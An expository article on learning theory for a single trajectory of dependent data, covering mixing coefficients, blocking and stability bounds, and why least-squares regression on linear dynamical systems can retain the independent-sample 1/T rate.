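# Learning from a single trajectory of dependent data: when the independent-sample rate survives

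## What changes when the data are one trajectory instead of independent samples?

Statistical learning theory studies how well a rule fitted to a finite set of examples predicts new ones. Its standard results assume that the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that all are drawn from the same distribution and knowing some of them gives no information about the rest. Much data instead comes as a trajectory, a single time-ordered sequence from one run of a process, in which each observation depends to some degree on the ones before it. Hourly temperatures at a weather station, the sensor log of a robot and the words of a book are all trajectories.

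Observations from a single trajectory can carry less information than the same number of independent samples. If today's temperature mostly repeats yesterday's, for example, a thousand consecutive daily readings reveal less about the climate than a thousand readings from days scattered over many centuries. Many theoretical guarantees account for this by replacing the number of observations, T, with a smaller effective number. For some estimators, especially least squares with a correct model, this reduction is unnecessary once the trajectory is long enough. Whether it applies depends on the quantity one wants to estimate, the noise, and how error is defined.

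### Regression along a trajectory

The usual model, which Ziemann and Tu (2022), in *Learning with little mixing*, adopt along with much of the field, is

Y_t = f(X_t) + W_t, for t = 0, 1, …, T−1.

In the model Y_t = f(X_t) + W_t, X_t is the input at time t, Y_t is the target, f is an unknown function and W_t is the noise. If Y_t = X_{t+1}, the target is the system's next state, so learning f means learning the system's dynamics. If f is also linear, then X_{t+1} = AX_t + W_t for some matrix A. This process is a linear dynamical system, and engineers use the term "system identification" for recovering A.

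Least squares picks, from a class of candidate functions g, the one with the smallest average squared error (1/T) Σ (Y_t − g(X_t))² on the observed trajectory. For the scalar system X_{t+1} = aX_t + W_t, the resulting estimate of a is Σ X_t X_{t+1} divided by Σ X_t². The computation is the same as for independent pairs, but the distribution of the estimate's error can differ.

Ziemann and Tu assume that the noise W_t has expected value zero given everything observed before it, including the current input. Such noise is called martingale difference noise. This assumption is weaker than independence. For example, it allows large noise to tend to follow large noise, as in financial returns, as long as the mean stays zero whatever the past. A model class is strongly realizable if it contains the true conditional expectation of the target given the whole past, and misspecified otherwise. If the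 class is strongly realizable, its residuals are automatically martingale difference noise.

### Stationarity, ergodicity and mixing

A process is stationary if the joint distribution of any stretch of it doesn't depend on when the stretch begins. In a toy weather model, each day is wet or dry, and tomorrow repeats today with probability 0.95. This is a Markov chain, meaning that the next state depends on the past only through the present state. If the first day is wet with probability one half, so is every later day, and the process is stationary. The days are still not independent. *Stability Bounds for Stationary φ-mixing and β-mixing Processes* (Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2008) explicitly distinguishes stationarity from independence.

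Ergodicity means that averages over time along one trajectory converge to expected values under the stationary distribution. In the toy model, the fraction of wet days tends to one half, so one long record is enough to learn it. *Learning from many trajectories* (Tu, Frostig and Soltanolkotabi, 2022) gives a cautionary example of a process that is not ergodic, which draws a single Gaussian vector and then repeats it forever. The process is stationary and every observation is Gaussian, but the trajectory contains only one draw, so a regression in two or more dimensions has no unique solution however large T becomes.

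Ergodicity in this sense carries no information about speed. A lamp that switches on and off every second, starting at random, has time averages that settle at one half, but its present state determines its state at every future second. Mixing rules this out by requiring the influence of the past to fade. (Usage varies: Kachaiev, Villa and Rosasco (2026), in *Learning ergodic dynamical systems from a finite trajectory*, reserve "ergodic" for processes whose distribution approaches the stationary one geometrically fast from every starting state, which the lamp does not do.)

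The mixing time τ measures how long the fading takes. *Least Squares Regression with Markovian Data* (Bresler, Nagaraj and colleagues, 2020) defines it as the first t at which the distribution of the state after t steps, from the worst starting state, is within total variation distance 1/4 of the stationary distribution. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. After ℓτ steps it is at most 2^(−ℓ). In the weather model the distance after t steps is ½ · 0.9^t, which first drops below 1/4 at t = 7, so the mixing time is a week.

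Mixing coefficients similarly measure dependence between past and future for processes that need not be Markov chains. The coefficient φ(k) is the largest amount by which any event in the past can shift the probability of any event at least k steps later. The coefficient β(k) averages this largest shift over possible pasts instead of taking the worst one. The coefficient α(k) is the largest gap between the joint probability of a past event and an event at least k steps later and the product of their separate probabilities. A process is φ-, β- or α-mixing if the corresponding coefficient tends to zero as k grows. *Basic Properties of Strong Mixing Conditions. A Survey and Some Open Questions* (Bradley, 2005) records the ordering 2α ≤ β ≤ φ, so φ-mixing implies β-mixing, which implies α-mixing. Neither converse holds.

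In the weather model, β(k) and φ(k) both equal ½ · 0.9^k, and α(k) is half that. The 0.9 is the second eigenvalue of the chain's transition matrix. *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (2026) relies on a bound of the same form, a constant times the k-th power of the second eigenvalue.

The coefficients β(k) and φ(k) behave very differently for the process X_{t+1} = 0.9X_t + W_t with Gaussian noise. If the state starts 1,000 standard deviations from its mean, it is still about 120 standard deviations away twenty steps later, so the past still determines the present almost completely. Because β(k) averages over past states and such extreme states are very rare, it decays geometrically. But φ(k) takes the worst case, so it equals 1 for every k. Theorems for φ-mixing data therefore do not directly cover even the simplest linear system with Gaussian noise.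 Ziemann and Tu avoid a closely related difficulty by truncating the noise, which keeps the state bounded and changes the trajectory only with small probability. The worst-case mixing time of the process with Gaussian noise is also infinite. In informal comparisons, τ instead stands for the time scale on which correlations decay, which is about 1/(1−a) for a process with coefficient a, or ten steps here.

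The word "stability" has two unrelated uses in this literature. A system is stable if the effect of past states and shocks dies out. For a linear system, as Tu and colleagues note, this means that the spectral radius of A (the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues) is below one, and the mixing time grows without limit as the radius approaches one. Algorithmic stability is a property of the learner. Mohri and Rostamizadeh call an algorithm stable if changing one training example changes the loss of its output by at most a small amount at any test point. Neither kind of stability implies the other. An algorithm that always predicts zero is perfectly stable even when the system is unstable, while a rule that copies the label of the nearest training input is not stable even when the effect of past shocks dies out quickly.

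### What counts as fresh data

The excess risk of a learned predictor is its expected loss on fresh data minus that of the best predictor in the class. For squared loss and a correct model, it equals the expected value of (f̂(X) − f(X))², where f̂ is the fitted function, f is the true function, and X is a fresh input. The meaning of "fresh" is clear for i.i.d. data, but papers define it differently for a trajectory.

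Ziemann and Tu test on a new, independent trajectory with the same distribution as the training trajectory, and average the error over its T steps. Bresler and colleagues draw a single test input from the stationary distribution, independently of the training data. Kachaiev and colleagues also measure error under the stationary distribution, but let the training trajectory start anywhere, so they must account for the early steps, before the process settles.

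If the process starts in its stationary distribution, the new-trajectory and stationary-draw versions of the risk are equal, because every step of the new trajectory has that distribution. Otherwise they can differ. Suppose the true coefficient is a = 0.9, the noise variance is 1 and the fitted coefficient is 0.91, so the excess squared error at a state x is 0.0001x². The stationary variance of the state is 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.26, so the excess risk under the stationary distribution is about 0.000526. On a trajectory that starts at zero, the state after one step has variance 1, so the expected excess error there is only 0.0001. These early steps matter little over a long trajectory. At a = 1, however, the process is a random walk and has no stationary distribution. The risk along a trajectory of fixed length is still defined, but the typical size of the state grows with the length, and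 so does the excess error caused by a given error in the coefficient.

For this reason, Tu and colleagues allow the test trajectory to have its own length, T′. They also compare the averaged risk with a "final step" version that counts only the error at time T′. They find the two comparable unless the variance of the inputs grows substantially over time.

A forecaster wants the error on the continuation of the same trajectory that supplied the training data, which none of the quantities above quite measures. In the example above, the next prediction has nine times the average excess error if the last observed state is three standard deviations from the mean, and no excess error if that state is zero. Mohri and Rostamizadeh define risk conditionally on the training sample for this reason, and remark that the earlier studies they knew of had assumed independent test points. They also bound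 how much the choice between dependent and independent test points changes the risk on average. Dropping the last b training points to leave a gap before the test point changes the risk by at most b times the algorithm's stability constant, and the dependence that remains across the gap adds at most β(b) times the maximum loss. Both terms can be small for a stable algorithm on a process that mixes quickly.

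### The benchmarks for independent data

The generalisation gap is the difference between a predictor's expected loss on fresh data and its average loss on the training data. For a single predictor chosen before seeing the data, the gap is the error of a sample average. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) bounds it with Hoeffding's inequality. For a loss between 0 and 1 and n independent examples, the gap exceeds √(log(1/δ)/(2n)) with probability at most δ. At n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this bound is about 0.012. It scales as 1/√n, so four times the data halves it.

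Excess risk in a well-behaved regression shrinks faster, at a rate of 1/n. With d parameters and noise variance σ², least squares on independent data has an excess risk of about σ²d/n. The errors in the estimated coefficients are of order 1/√n, but excess risk grows with the square of those errors because the expected loss is flat at its minimum. Mourtada (2019) proved in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* that when the linear model is correct, no estimator has a smaller worst-case excess risk than ordinary least squares, and that this risk is at least σ²d/(n − d + 1) for any distribution of the inputs. For centred Gaussian inputs it is σ²d/(n − d − 1). With ten parameters, unit noise variance and 10,000 examples, both expressions round to 0.0010.

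A "1/T rate" for trajectories refers to this second quantity, excess risk or squared error. The gap of a fixed predictor generally does not shrink like 1/T, even for independent data.

Averaged over training sets, the generalization gap of a fitted predictor can shrink at the same 1/n rate as its excess risk. In *Fast Rate Information-theoretic Bounds on Generalization Errors*, Wu, Manton and colleagues (2023) estimate a Gaussian mean by the sample average under squared loss. The excess risk is σ²/n and the expected gap is 2σ²/n. But the gap varies much more than this from one training set to another. With n = 10,000, it fluctuates by about 0.014σ², some seventy times its expected value of 0.0002σ², because the training loss is itself a noisy average.

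The same reduction in effective sample size can increase the bounds in two papers by different factors, because the bounds depend on n differently. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data* (2026) bounds the generalisation gap, and dependence inflates that bound by √τ. Replacing n by T/τ in 1/√n gives this factor, while the same replacement in σ²d/n increases the bound by a factor of τ.

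### How much is a correlated observation worth?

For the sample mean of a scalar linear system, the discount is real and easy to compute. Let X_{t+1} = aX_t + W_t with |a| < 1, where the W_t are independent with mean zero and variance σ², and suppose the process starts in its stationary distribution. The variance v of each observation satisfies v = a²v + σ², so v = σ²/(1 − a²). Observations k steps apart have covariance a^k · v, because each step multiplies the state by a and adds noise independent of the earlier states.

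The variance of the average of T observations is the sum of all pairwise covariances divided by T². There are T terms with s = t, and 2(T − k) terms at each lag k, which gives

Var(mean) = (v/T) · [1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/T) a^k], with k running from 1 to T − 1.

For large T the bracket approaches 1 + 2a/(1 − a) = (1 + a)/(1 − a). Independent draws with the same variance would give v/T, so correlation multiplies the variance by this factor. At a = 0.9 the factor is 19, and 10,000 observations estimate the mean about as precisely as 526 independent ones. With unit noise the standard error of the mean is 0.1, compared with 0.023 for independent draws. The product of v and this factor is the long-run variance, which is the variance of a normalised sum over time, including all covariances between different times.

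The variance of the sample mean still falls as 1/T with trajectory length T. Dependence changes only the constant, through the covariances between samples. The same kind of covariance term also arises for estimates other than sample means. *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026) points to it in the variance of the gradient estimates that a robot computes from its own correlated experience.

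When a = −0.9, the factor is 1/19, so 10,000 observations are worth 190,000 independent ones. This happens because a value above the mean tends to be followed by one below it, and the errors cancel. With Gaussian noise, the processes with a = 0.9 and a = −0.9 have identical mixing coefficients, since flipping the sign of every second observation turns one into the other. A mixing time alone therefore cannot determine how much a trajectory is worth, because it measures how long dependence lasts but not whether the dependence hurts the estimate in question.

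Even at a = 0.9, least squares estimates a from the same 10,000 observations with an excess risk of about σ²/T, the i.i.d. benchmark with d = 1. The factor of 19 in the mean's error is absent here because each W_t is unpredictable from the past, which makes the covariances that caused it vanish.

### Three claims about the rate

When someone writes that learning from a trajectory is "as fast as" learning from independent data, the phrase can cover any of the following.

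1. The error has the same exponent in T. A bound of τσ²d/T qualifies, although it is τ times the benchmark.
2. The leading constant is also free of the mixing time. The bound looks like σ²d/T, up to a fixed numerical factor, plus terms that involve τ but shrink faster than 1/T. The trajectory length beyond which those extra terms are smaller than the leading one is the burn-in.
3. No mixing is needed at all. The rate holds even if the influence of the past never fades.

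Two error rates with the same exponent in T can still differ by a large constant factor. With d = 10, σ² = 1, τ = 100 and a million observations, τσ²d/T is 0.001 and σ²d/T is 0.00001. Bresler and colleagues show that σ²d/T is attainable up to logarithmic factors if the noise is independent of the inputs, but that no algorithm can avoid the factor τ in the worst case if the linear model may be wrong. *Nearly Instance-Optimal Parameter Recovery from Many Trajectories via Hellinger Localization* (2025) describes the τ-fold loss as typical of mixing-based analyses, since the standard blocking technique uses only one observation per mixing time. It credits Ziemann and Tu with showing that the mixing time affects only the burn-in for a broad family of realizable regressions. Their leading term matches the independent-data rate up to a numerical factor. *Generalization for slowly mixing processes*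 (2023) gives a generalisation bound that also depends additively on τ, for φ-mixing data of essentially low dimension and a predictor with very small training error on nearly every point.

Even a leading term without τ does not guarantee the same error as with independent data. *Sharp Rates in Dependent Learning Theory* (Ziemann, Tu and colleagues, 2024) obtains leading terms that reflect dependence only through a variance, even for misspecified classes. But that variance includes covariances between different times. For example, the sample mean is the least-squares estimate over constant functions, and its residuals are predictable from the past. Its variance term is the long-run variance, so the factor of 19 returns even though the formula contains no mixing time.

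The claim that no mixing is needed is false in general, as the endlessly copied Gaussian vector shows, but it can hold for particular systems. Ziemann and Tu cite results on linear dynamical systems in which a lack of ergodicity does not slow learning. In such a system, unlike the copied vector, new noise can enter at every step and push the state in directions the earlier data had not covered. This gives least squares new information even when the effects of old shocks never fade.

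## Why do many bounds divide the sample size by the mixing time?

The usual way to prove a guarantee for a trajectory is to extract a smaller set of nearly independent pieces from it and apply a theorem about independent data to them. The number of pieces then replaces the number of observations in the bound.

### Cutting the trajectory into blocks

Sergei Bernstein introduced the standard technique, blocking, in 1927, and learning theorists mostly use a version that Bin Yu published in 1994. For example, suppose a trajectory has T = 100,000 observations and β(k) = exp(−k/50). One "sticky" process with exactly this coefficient copies its previous value at each step with probability exp(−1/50), about 0.98, and otherwise draws a new value from a fixed continuous distribution. Suppose we want to know the expected loss of one predictor, chosen in advance, whose loss always lies between 0 and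 1.

1. Cut the trajectory into consecutive blocks of length k. With k = 500 there are 200 blocks.
2. Keep every second block. This leaves μ = T/(2k) = 100 blocks, with 500 unused observations between each block and the next.
3. Replace the kept blocks by independent copies. Each copy has the same distribution as the original block, including the dependence inside it, but the copies are independent of each other. This changes the probability of any event by at most (μ − 1)β(k), which is 99 · exp(−10), or about 0.0045.
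4. Apply a theorem for independent data to the 100 block averages.
5. Do the same for the other 100 blocks. The average loss over the whole trajectory is the mean of the two half-averages, so if it is too low by more than ε, at least one of them is too. The replacement cost for both halves together is about 0.009.

The factor μ − 1 in step 3 comes from detaching the blocks one at a time. Making the second block independent of the first changes any probability by at most β(k), making the third independent of the first two adds at most another β(k), and so on. (Some Markov chains also allow cuts at random restart times, into regeneration cycles that are exactly independent.)

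In step 4, by Hoeffding's inequality, the average of μ independent block averages is too low by more than ε with probability at most exp(−2με²). The total failure probability is therefore at most 2exp(−2με²) + 2(μ − 1)β(k). Setting this to 0.05 gives ε = 0.139. For 100,000 independent observations, the same inequality gives ε = 0.0039. The bound for the trajectory is 36 times as wide, mostly because 100 blocks replace 100,000 observations.

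Longer blocks make the replacement cheaper but leave fewer blocks:

| Block length k | Blocks in each half | Replacement cost, both halves | ε at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 200 | 2.68 | no bound |
| 400 | 125 | 0.083 | no bound |
| 500 | 100 | 0.009 | 0.139 |
| 1,000 | 50 | below 0.000001 | 0.192 |

At k = 400 the dependence term already exceeds the allowed 0.05, and at k = 250 it exceeds 1, which makes the bound vacuous. Because this term adds up over all the blocks, each block has to be about ten times as long as the time scale of 50 on which dependence decays. In general, k has to be around τ log T. The "effective sample size T/τ" leaves out this logarithm and the factor of two from the unused blocks.

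### A bound for every predictor in a class

A learning algorithm chooses its predictor after seeing the data, so a bound for one fixed predictor is not enough. In *Rademacher Complexity Bounds for Non-I.I.D. Processes*, Mohri and Rostamizadeh extend the argument to all functions in a class H at once. They measure the size of H by its Rademacher complexity, which for m observations z_1, …, z_m is the expected value of (2/m) · sup |Σ σ_i h(z_i)|, where the σ_i are random signs and the supremum runs over all h in H. It is large if H contains functions that fit noise well.

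Let H be a set of loss functions with values between 0 and M, one for each predictor. Let the process be stationary and β-mixing, with T = 2kμ and δ > 2(μ − 1)β(k). Then with probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + ℛ_μ(H) + M · √(log(2/δ′)/(2μ)), where δ′ = δ − 2(μ − 1)β(k).

Here R(h) is the expected loss, R̂(h) is the average loss over all T observations, and ℛ_μ(H) is the Rademacher complexity for μ independent observations. In the example above, the last term is 0.139 if M = 1.

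The same reduction in sample size affects the middle term. In the proof, Mohri and Rostamizadeh split the sum over blocks into k smaller sums, one over the first observation of every block, one over the second, and so on. Each smaller sum contains only μ independent observations, and averaging the k sums does not improve the bound. For linear functions whose weights and inputs have norm at most 1, the complexity is at most 2/√μ, which is 0.2 for 100 blocks, compared with 0.006 for 100,000 independent observations.

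*Uniform Risk Bounds for Learning with Dependent Data Sequences* (2023) objects to this loss of sample size and to the presence of β(k), which is often unknown and hard to estimate from the data. The second objection is serious in practice because one can't choose k or compute δ′ without a value for β(k). Mohri and Rostamizadeh point out elsewhere that one can sometimes check mixing assumptions and estimate the parameters, for instance for Gaussian or Markov processes. Otherwise, the theorem guarantees that learning is possible but doesn't give a numerical bound.

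### Replacing one observation disturbs its neighbours

Algorithmic stability gives bounds that depend on the learner instead of the hypothesis class. Let s be the learner's stability constant, the largest change in loss that altering one training example can cause. With i.i.d. data, swapping a training example with a fresh test example leaves the joint distribution unchanged. The swap turns the training loss on that example into a test loss for a predictor whose loss differs from the original's by at most s, so the expected generalisation gap is at most s.

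On a trajectory, this swap does change the joint distribution, because the neighbouring observations depend on the original value and not on its replacement. In the toy weather model, where each day repeats the previous one with probability 0.95, three wet days in a row are 361 times as likely as a dry day between two wet ones. If an independent draw replaces the middle day, the two patterns become equally likely.

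To deal with this, Mohri and Rostamizadeh extend their treatment of the test point and also discard b observations on each side of the one they replace. What remains is at most four blocks, which they then treat as independent. Stability and mixing again contribute one term each, and the expected generalisation gap is at most

(6b + 1)s + 3β(b)M.

Learners such as kernel ridge regression and support vector machines have a stability constant s of order 1/T if the regularisation is fixed. With s = 1/T, M = 1 and the process from the earlier example, the best choice of b is about 345, which gives a bound of about 0.024, compared with 0.00001 for independent data.

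The gap also varies around its expected value, and dependence can weaken the bound on this variation by more than dividing T by τ would. For φ-mixing processes, the concentration inequality that Mohri and Rostamizadeh use multiplies the size of these deviations by 1 + 2Σφ(i), which is about 100 if φ(k) = exp(−k/50). Replacing T by T/50 in a bound of order 1/√T would increase the bound by a factor of only about 7.

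For β-mixing processes they use blocks again, but leave only short spaces between long blocks to discard fewer observations. The resulting rate is still slow. If β(k) decays like k^(−3) and s is of order 1/T, their bound on the gap shrinks as T^(−1/8).

### Online learning with a delay

An online learner chooses parameters w(t) before seeing observation t, then incurs a loss on that observation. Its regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed parameters in hindsight. If the data are i.i.d. and the loss is convex, the average of the w(t) has an expected excess risk of at most the expected regret divided by the number of observations, T, since the loss on each observation is an unbiased estimate of the risk of the parameters chosen before it arrived. Bounding the risk this way is called online-to-batch conversion.

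On a trajectory, the next observation depends on earlier ones, so a learner's loss on it can be a biased estimate of its risk. *The Generalization Ability of Online Algorithms for Dependent Data* (Agarwal and Duchi, 2011) gives a counterexample that amounts to the toy weather model. A wet day has value +1, a dry day has value −1, and the loss of a number w between −1 and 1 is w times today's value. Every fixed w has expected loss zero under the stationary distribution. But a learner that always plays the opposite of yesterday's value has an expected loss of −0.9 per day, while the best fixed w in hindsight gains only about √T in total over T days. The learner's regret is therefore close to −0.9T. The i.i.d. argument would turn this into an excess risk of about −0.9, but excess risk cannot be negative.

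Agarwal and Duchi solve this by testing w(t) on the observation k steps later, whose distribution given the past is close to the stationary one. The learner's loss at that later time comes from its newer parameters, so they also require the parameters to change slowly from step to step. They call this stability too, but it neither implies nor follows from stability under replacing one example. The T delayed tests form k interleaved sequences of about T/k tests each. Within each sequence, the errors behave almost like martingale differences, and their average over the trajectory is of order √(k/T), up to logarithms. If mixing is geometric, k is again about τ log T.

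The analysis also covers predictions on the continuation of the training trajectory. Over the next m steps, the average excess loss exceeds the stationary excess risk by at most (φ(k) + (k − 1)/m) times the maximum loss. The (k − 1)/m term allows for the maximum loss on each of the first k − 1 steps, and the mixing coefficient φ(k) bounds the effect of dependence on the later steps.

Abélès, Clerico and Neu (2024), in *Generalization bounds for mixing processes via delayed online-to-PAC conversions*, remove the requirement that parameters change slowly. They analyse an arbitrary learning algorithm by comparing it with an imaginary online learner. At each step, the imaginary learner picks a probability distribution over predictors and incurs a penalty equal to their loss on the current observation minus their expected loss. The generalisation gap of the real algorithm equals the imaginary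 learner's regret against it, divided by T, minus the imaginary learner's average penalty. With i.i.d. data, the penalties are martingale differences, so their average is small.

For dependent data, Abélès and colleagues let the imaginary learner see each observation only after a delay of d steps. Its choice then has little connection with the observation that tests it. But the delay increases the regret. A standard construction runs d copies of the learner in rotation, so each copy sees only T/d observations. For losses between 0 and 1 and geometric mixing, the result is

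gap ≤ (τ log T + 1) · KL/(ηT) + η/2 + C/T + √(2(τ log T + 1) log(1/δ)/T).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the algorithm's output distribution and a distribution fixed before seeing the data. The constant η > 0 is also fixed in advance, and C measures the initial strength of the dependence. With τ = 50, T = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.19, whereas it would be 0.008 for independent data.

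For general losses, no online algorithm can guarantee regret below order √(dT) with a delay of d, so the part of the reduction that comes from the delayed learner is not simply due to a poor choice of algorithm. However, this lower bound is for the worst-case sequence of losses, and the losses along a given mixing trajectory may be much more benign.

The condition that Abélès and colleagues impose is also weaker than β-mixing. It only requires that, given the past up to d steps ago, the expected loss of any predictor isn't much below its stationary value. Suppose the loss is an independent part plus a slowly varying disturbance of size 0.001. The β coefficient of the loss can stay large even at long lags, though the disturbance hardly matters, whereas their coefficient is at most of order 0.001 at every lag.

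If the dependence decays like a power d^(−r), their bound typically shrinks as T^(−r/(1+2r)), so slow decay affects the exponent as well as the constant. At r = 3 the rate is T^(−3/7), which is much faster than the T^(−1/8) from the stability argument but still slower than T^(−1/2).

Some recent bounds still grow with the mixing time τ. *On the Generalization Gap of Streaming Federated Learning with Markovian Data* (Kavian, Sefidgaran and colleagues, 2026) studies next-token predictors that several devices train jointly, each on its own stream of data. Its bound on the generalisation gap is proportional to √τ.

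### Faster rates that keep the mixing time

Some of these methods also give an error of order 1/T. When the loss is strongly convex (it curves upward at least as fast as some fixed quadratic), Agarwal and Duchi obtain excess risk of order τ log T/T under geometric mixing, up to further logarithms. This has the fast exponent, but the leading term is still proportional to the mixing time τ.

Pierre Alquier and Olivier Wintenberger obtained an early result for squared loss in *Fast rates in learning with dependent observations*. Given a family of predictors for a φ-mixing time series, they construct a predictor whose risk exceeds that of the best member by a remainder of order 1/T. Earlier work had given 1/√T, which is the best possible rate in general. The 1/T rate alone doesn't show that the constant is the same as for i.i.d. data, because the constant could still grow with the mixing time.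 Abélès and colleagues remark that related bounds by Alquier, Wintenberger and a co-author contain unspecified constants that may be large.

Kuznetsov and Mohri later extended mixing bounds to non-stationary processes. They also obtained fast rates through local Rademacher complexity, which measures the complexity of only the part of the class near the best predictor.

*Uniform Error Bounds for Quantized Dynamical Models* (Metakalard, Lauer and colleagues, 2026) replaces blocks with single observations spaced k steps apart. This gives an effective sample size of μ′ = T/k, twice the T/(2k) from blocking. The earlier example would have 200 observations instead of 100 blocks, with the same total replacement term of 0.009.

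They consider models with p parameters, each stored with B bits, so the class contains at most 2^(Bp) models. For a loss between 0 and M, with probability at least 1 − δ every model satisfies

L ≤ L̂ + √(2MA·L̂/μ′) + 4MA/μ′,

where L is the expected loss, L̂ is the average loss on the spaced observations, A = Bp·log 2 + log(1/δ″), and δ″ = δ − (μ′ − 1)β(k). (Metakalard and colleagues print the formula for α(k) as their definition of β(k), but the replacement step needs the latter.)

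The proof uses Bernstein's inequality, which accounts for the variance of the loss. For a single observation, this variance is at most M times the expected loss. The variance of a block average is harder to control because it also includes the covariances between observations in the block. If the training loss is close to zero, the square-root term nearly vanishes and the bound shrinks as 1/μ′. This fast rate applies more narrowly than the least-squares benchmark σ²d/T, which holds however noisy the targets are.

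Metakalard and colleagues test both methods on 200,000 observations from X_{t+1} = 0.5X_t + W_t with unit noise variance. They fit a single 32-bit parameter and clip the data so that the squared loss is at most 36. With k = 21 and a training loss just under 1, blocking gives an upper bound of about 4.7 on the expected loss, and spaced observations give one below 1.8. A predictor that always outputs zero has an expected loss of about 1.3, so neither bound is tight enough to certify that the fitted model does better.

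In a second test, the system switches at random between three linear modes, and the fitted model has 12 parameters. The loss is again at most 36. With 80,000 observations and k = 21, the width of the bound falls from 19.2 with blocks to 10.4 with spaced observations. Metakalard and colleagues simply set δ′ and δ″ to 0.01 to compute these numbers, because the mixing coefficients of such a system are difficult to estimate.

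### Repeated data as the worst case

Ziemann and colleagues observe that dividing the sample size T by k is the right correction when every data point in a trajectory appears k times in a row. The trajectory then contains only T/k separate draws, and no analysis can recover more information than those draws provide.

Blocking with Hoeffding's inequality treats every trajectory this way, because the inequality uses only the range of the block averages. Suppose each loss is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The average of 500 losses has a standard deviation of 0.5 if they are identical and 0.022 if they are independent. In both cases the average lies between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality gives the same bound. Ziemann and colleagues point out that the factor k therefore remains even if all the data are independent, although Bernstein's inequality can avoid it.

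The bound is pessimistic even for the sticky process, which does repeat its values. Losses k steps apart have correlation exp(−k/50), so the variance of the average loss is about 100 times what it would be for independent draws. For estimating an expected loss, the trajectory is therefore equivalent to about 1,000 independent observations, but blocking gives an effective sample size of only 100.

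In regression, the information in repeated observations also depends on whether the noise repeats. If the sticky process copies the whole pair (X_t, Y_t), the noise W_t repeats along with the input, and further copies add no information about f. If it copies only the input and the noise is new at every step, the average of a thousand observations at the same input estimates f at that point with variance σ²/1,000. Both processes have β(k) = exp(−k/50), so blocking assigns them the same effective sample size, even though only the second has martingale difference noise.

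## Why can least squares keep the 1/T rate when the data are correlated?

Blocking does not account for whether the noise can be predicted from the past, but the error of least squares depends heavily on this. A scalar linear system is enough to show why.

### The error in a scalar system

Take the stationary system X_{t+1} = aX_t + W_t again, with |a| < 1, state variance v = σ²/(1 − a²), and noise that has mean zero and variance σ² given everything before it. Writing aX_t + W_t in place of X_{t+1} in the least-squares estimate â = ΣX_tX_{t+1} / ΣX_t² gives its error:

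â − a = ΣX_tW_t / ΣX_t².

The variance of the numerator is the sum of E[X_sW_sX_tW_t] over all pairs of times s and t. If s is earlier than t, then X_s, W_s and X_t all come before W_t, which has mean zero given all three. The expected product is therefore zero, even if X_s and X_t are almost identical. Only the T terms with s = t remain, and each equals vσ², so the numerator has variance Tvσ².

On a long trajectory, the denominator is close to its expected value, Tv. The variance of â is then about Tvσ²/(Tv)² = σ²/(Tv), which equals (1 − a²)/T. The one-step prediction has excess risk v(â − a)², which is about v(1 − a²)/T = σ²/T on average. The coefficient a cancels, and the result matches the benchmark for T independent pairs and one parameter.

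The lecture notes *Central Limit Theorem for Martingales* give the matching limit, in which √T(â − a) tends to a normal distribution with variance σ²/E[X_0²]. This variance is 1 − a² for a stationary start. In *Learning Without Mixing*, Simchowitz, Mania and colleagues (2018) prove a version for finite T with Gaussian noise. With probability 1 − δ, the error is of order √(log(1/δ)(1 − |a|)/T) if 1 − |a| exceeds a constant times log(1/δ)/T. They also show that no estimator achieves a better order.

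For 10,000 observations with unit noise variance, the formulas give:

| | a = 0 | a = 0.9 | a = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the state | 1 | 5.26 | 50.3 |
| Standard error of â | 0.0100 | 0.0044 | 0.0014 |
| Excess risk of the prediction | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Standard error of the sample mean | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Variance of the sample mean, relative to independent draws | 1 | 19 | 199 |

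At a = 0.99, the 10,000 observations give an estimate of the mean only about as precise as one from 50 independent draws. But their estimate of the coefficient is seven times as precise as one from 10,000 observations with a = 0.

The coefficient becomes easier to estimate as a approaches 1 because old shocks accumulate in the state. The state is then large compared with the next shock, and a slope is easier to estimate from large inputs than from small ones. (The noise variance σ² does not affect the precision of â, because doubling the noise also doubles the states.) A bound proportional to the mixing time would imply that slower-mixing systems are harder to learn, which Simchowitz and colleagues call qualitatively incorrect for linear systems. The excess risk stays the same, though, because larger states also magnify the effect of any remaining error in the coefficient.

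### Where the dependence goes

The usual proof for independent data holds all the inputs fixed and averages over the noise. This doesn't work here because W_t is part of X_{t+1}, so fixing the later states also restricts the noise. The argument above conditions only on the past, which is enough for the numerator but leaves the denominator random and dependent on the numerator.

One consequence is a small bias in â, of about −2a/T. For a = 0.99 and 10,000 observations, the squared bias is 2% of the variance of â. The squared bias shrinks like 1/T², while the variance shrinks like 1/T.

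The denominator also fluctuates, and it fluctuates more when mixing is slow. With Gaussian noise, the squares X_s² and X_t² have covariance 2v²a^(2k) if the times are k steps apart. Summing these covariances as for the sample mean gives ΣX_t² a relative standard deviation of about √(2(1 + a²)/(T(1 − a²))). For 10,000 observations, this is 4% at a = 0.9 and 14% at a = 0.99. But a denominator that is 4% too small makes the error in â only about 4% larger, and doesn't reduce the effective sample size by a factor of ten or a hundred. As T grows, this relative fluctuation tends to zero and the leading term remains σ²/T.

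The cancellation in the numerator doesn't require the process to be stationary or even the inputs to be past states. *SGD with Dependent Data* (2026) makes the same kind of noise assumption for linear regression with inputs that may depend on the past and need not be stationary.

### The basic inequality of least squares

Most function classes have no explicit formula like the one for â. Ziemann, Tsiamis and colleagues (2023), in *A Tutorial on the Non-Asymptotic Theory of System Identification*, derive a substitute that holds for any class containing the true function f. Let f̂ be the least-squares fit and let h = f̂ − f be its error. The residuals of f̂ are then W_t − h(X_t), while those of f are W_t. Since f̂ has the smallest sum of squares in the class,

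Σ(W_t − h(X_t))² ≤ ΣW_t².

Expanding the square and cancelling ΣW_t² gives the basic inequality:

Σh(X_t)² ≤ 2ΣW_t h(X_t).

The left side, a quadratic term, is the squared error at the training inputs. The right side, a noise term, measures how strongly the fitted function's error correlates with the noise.

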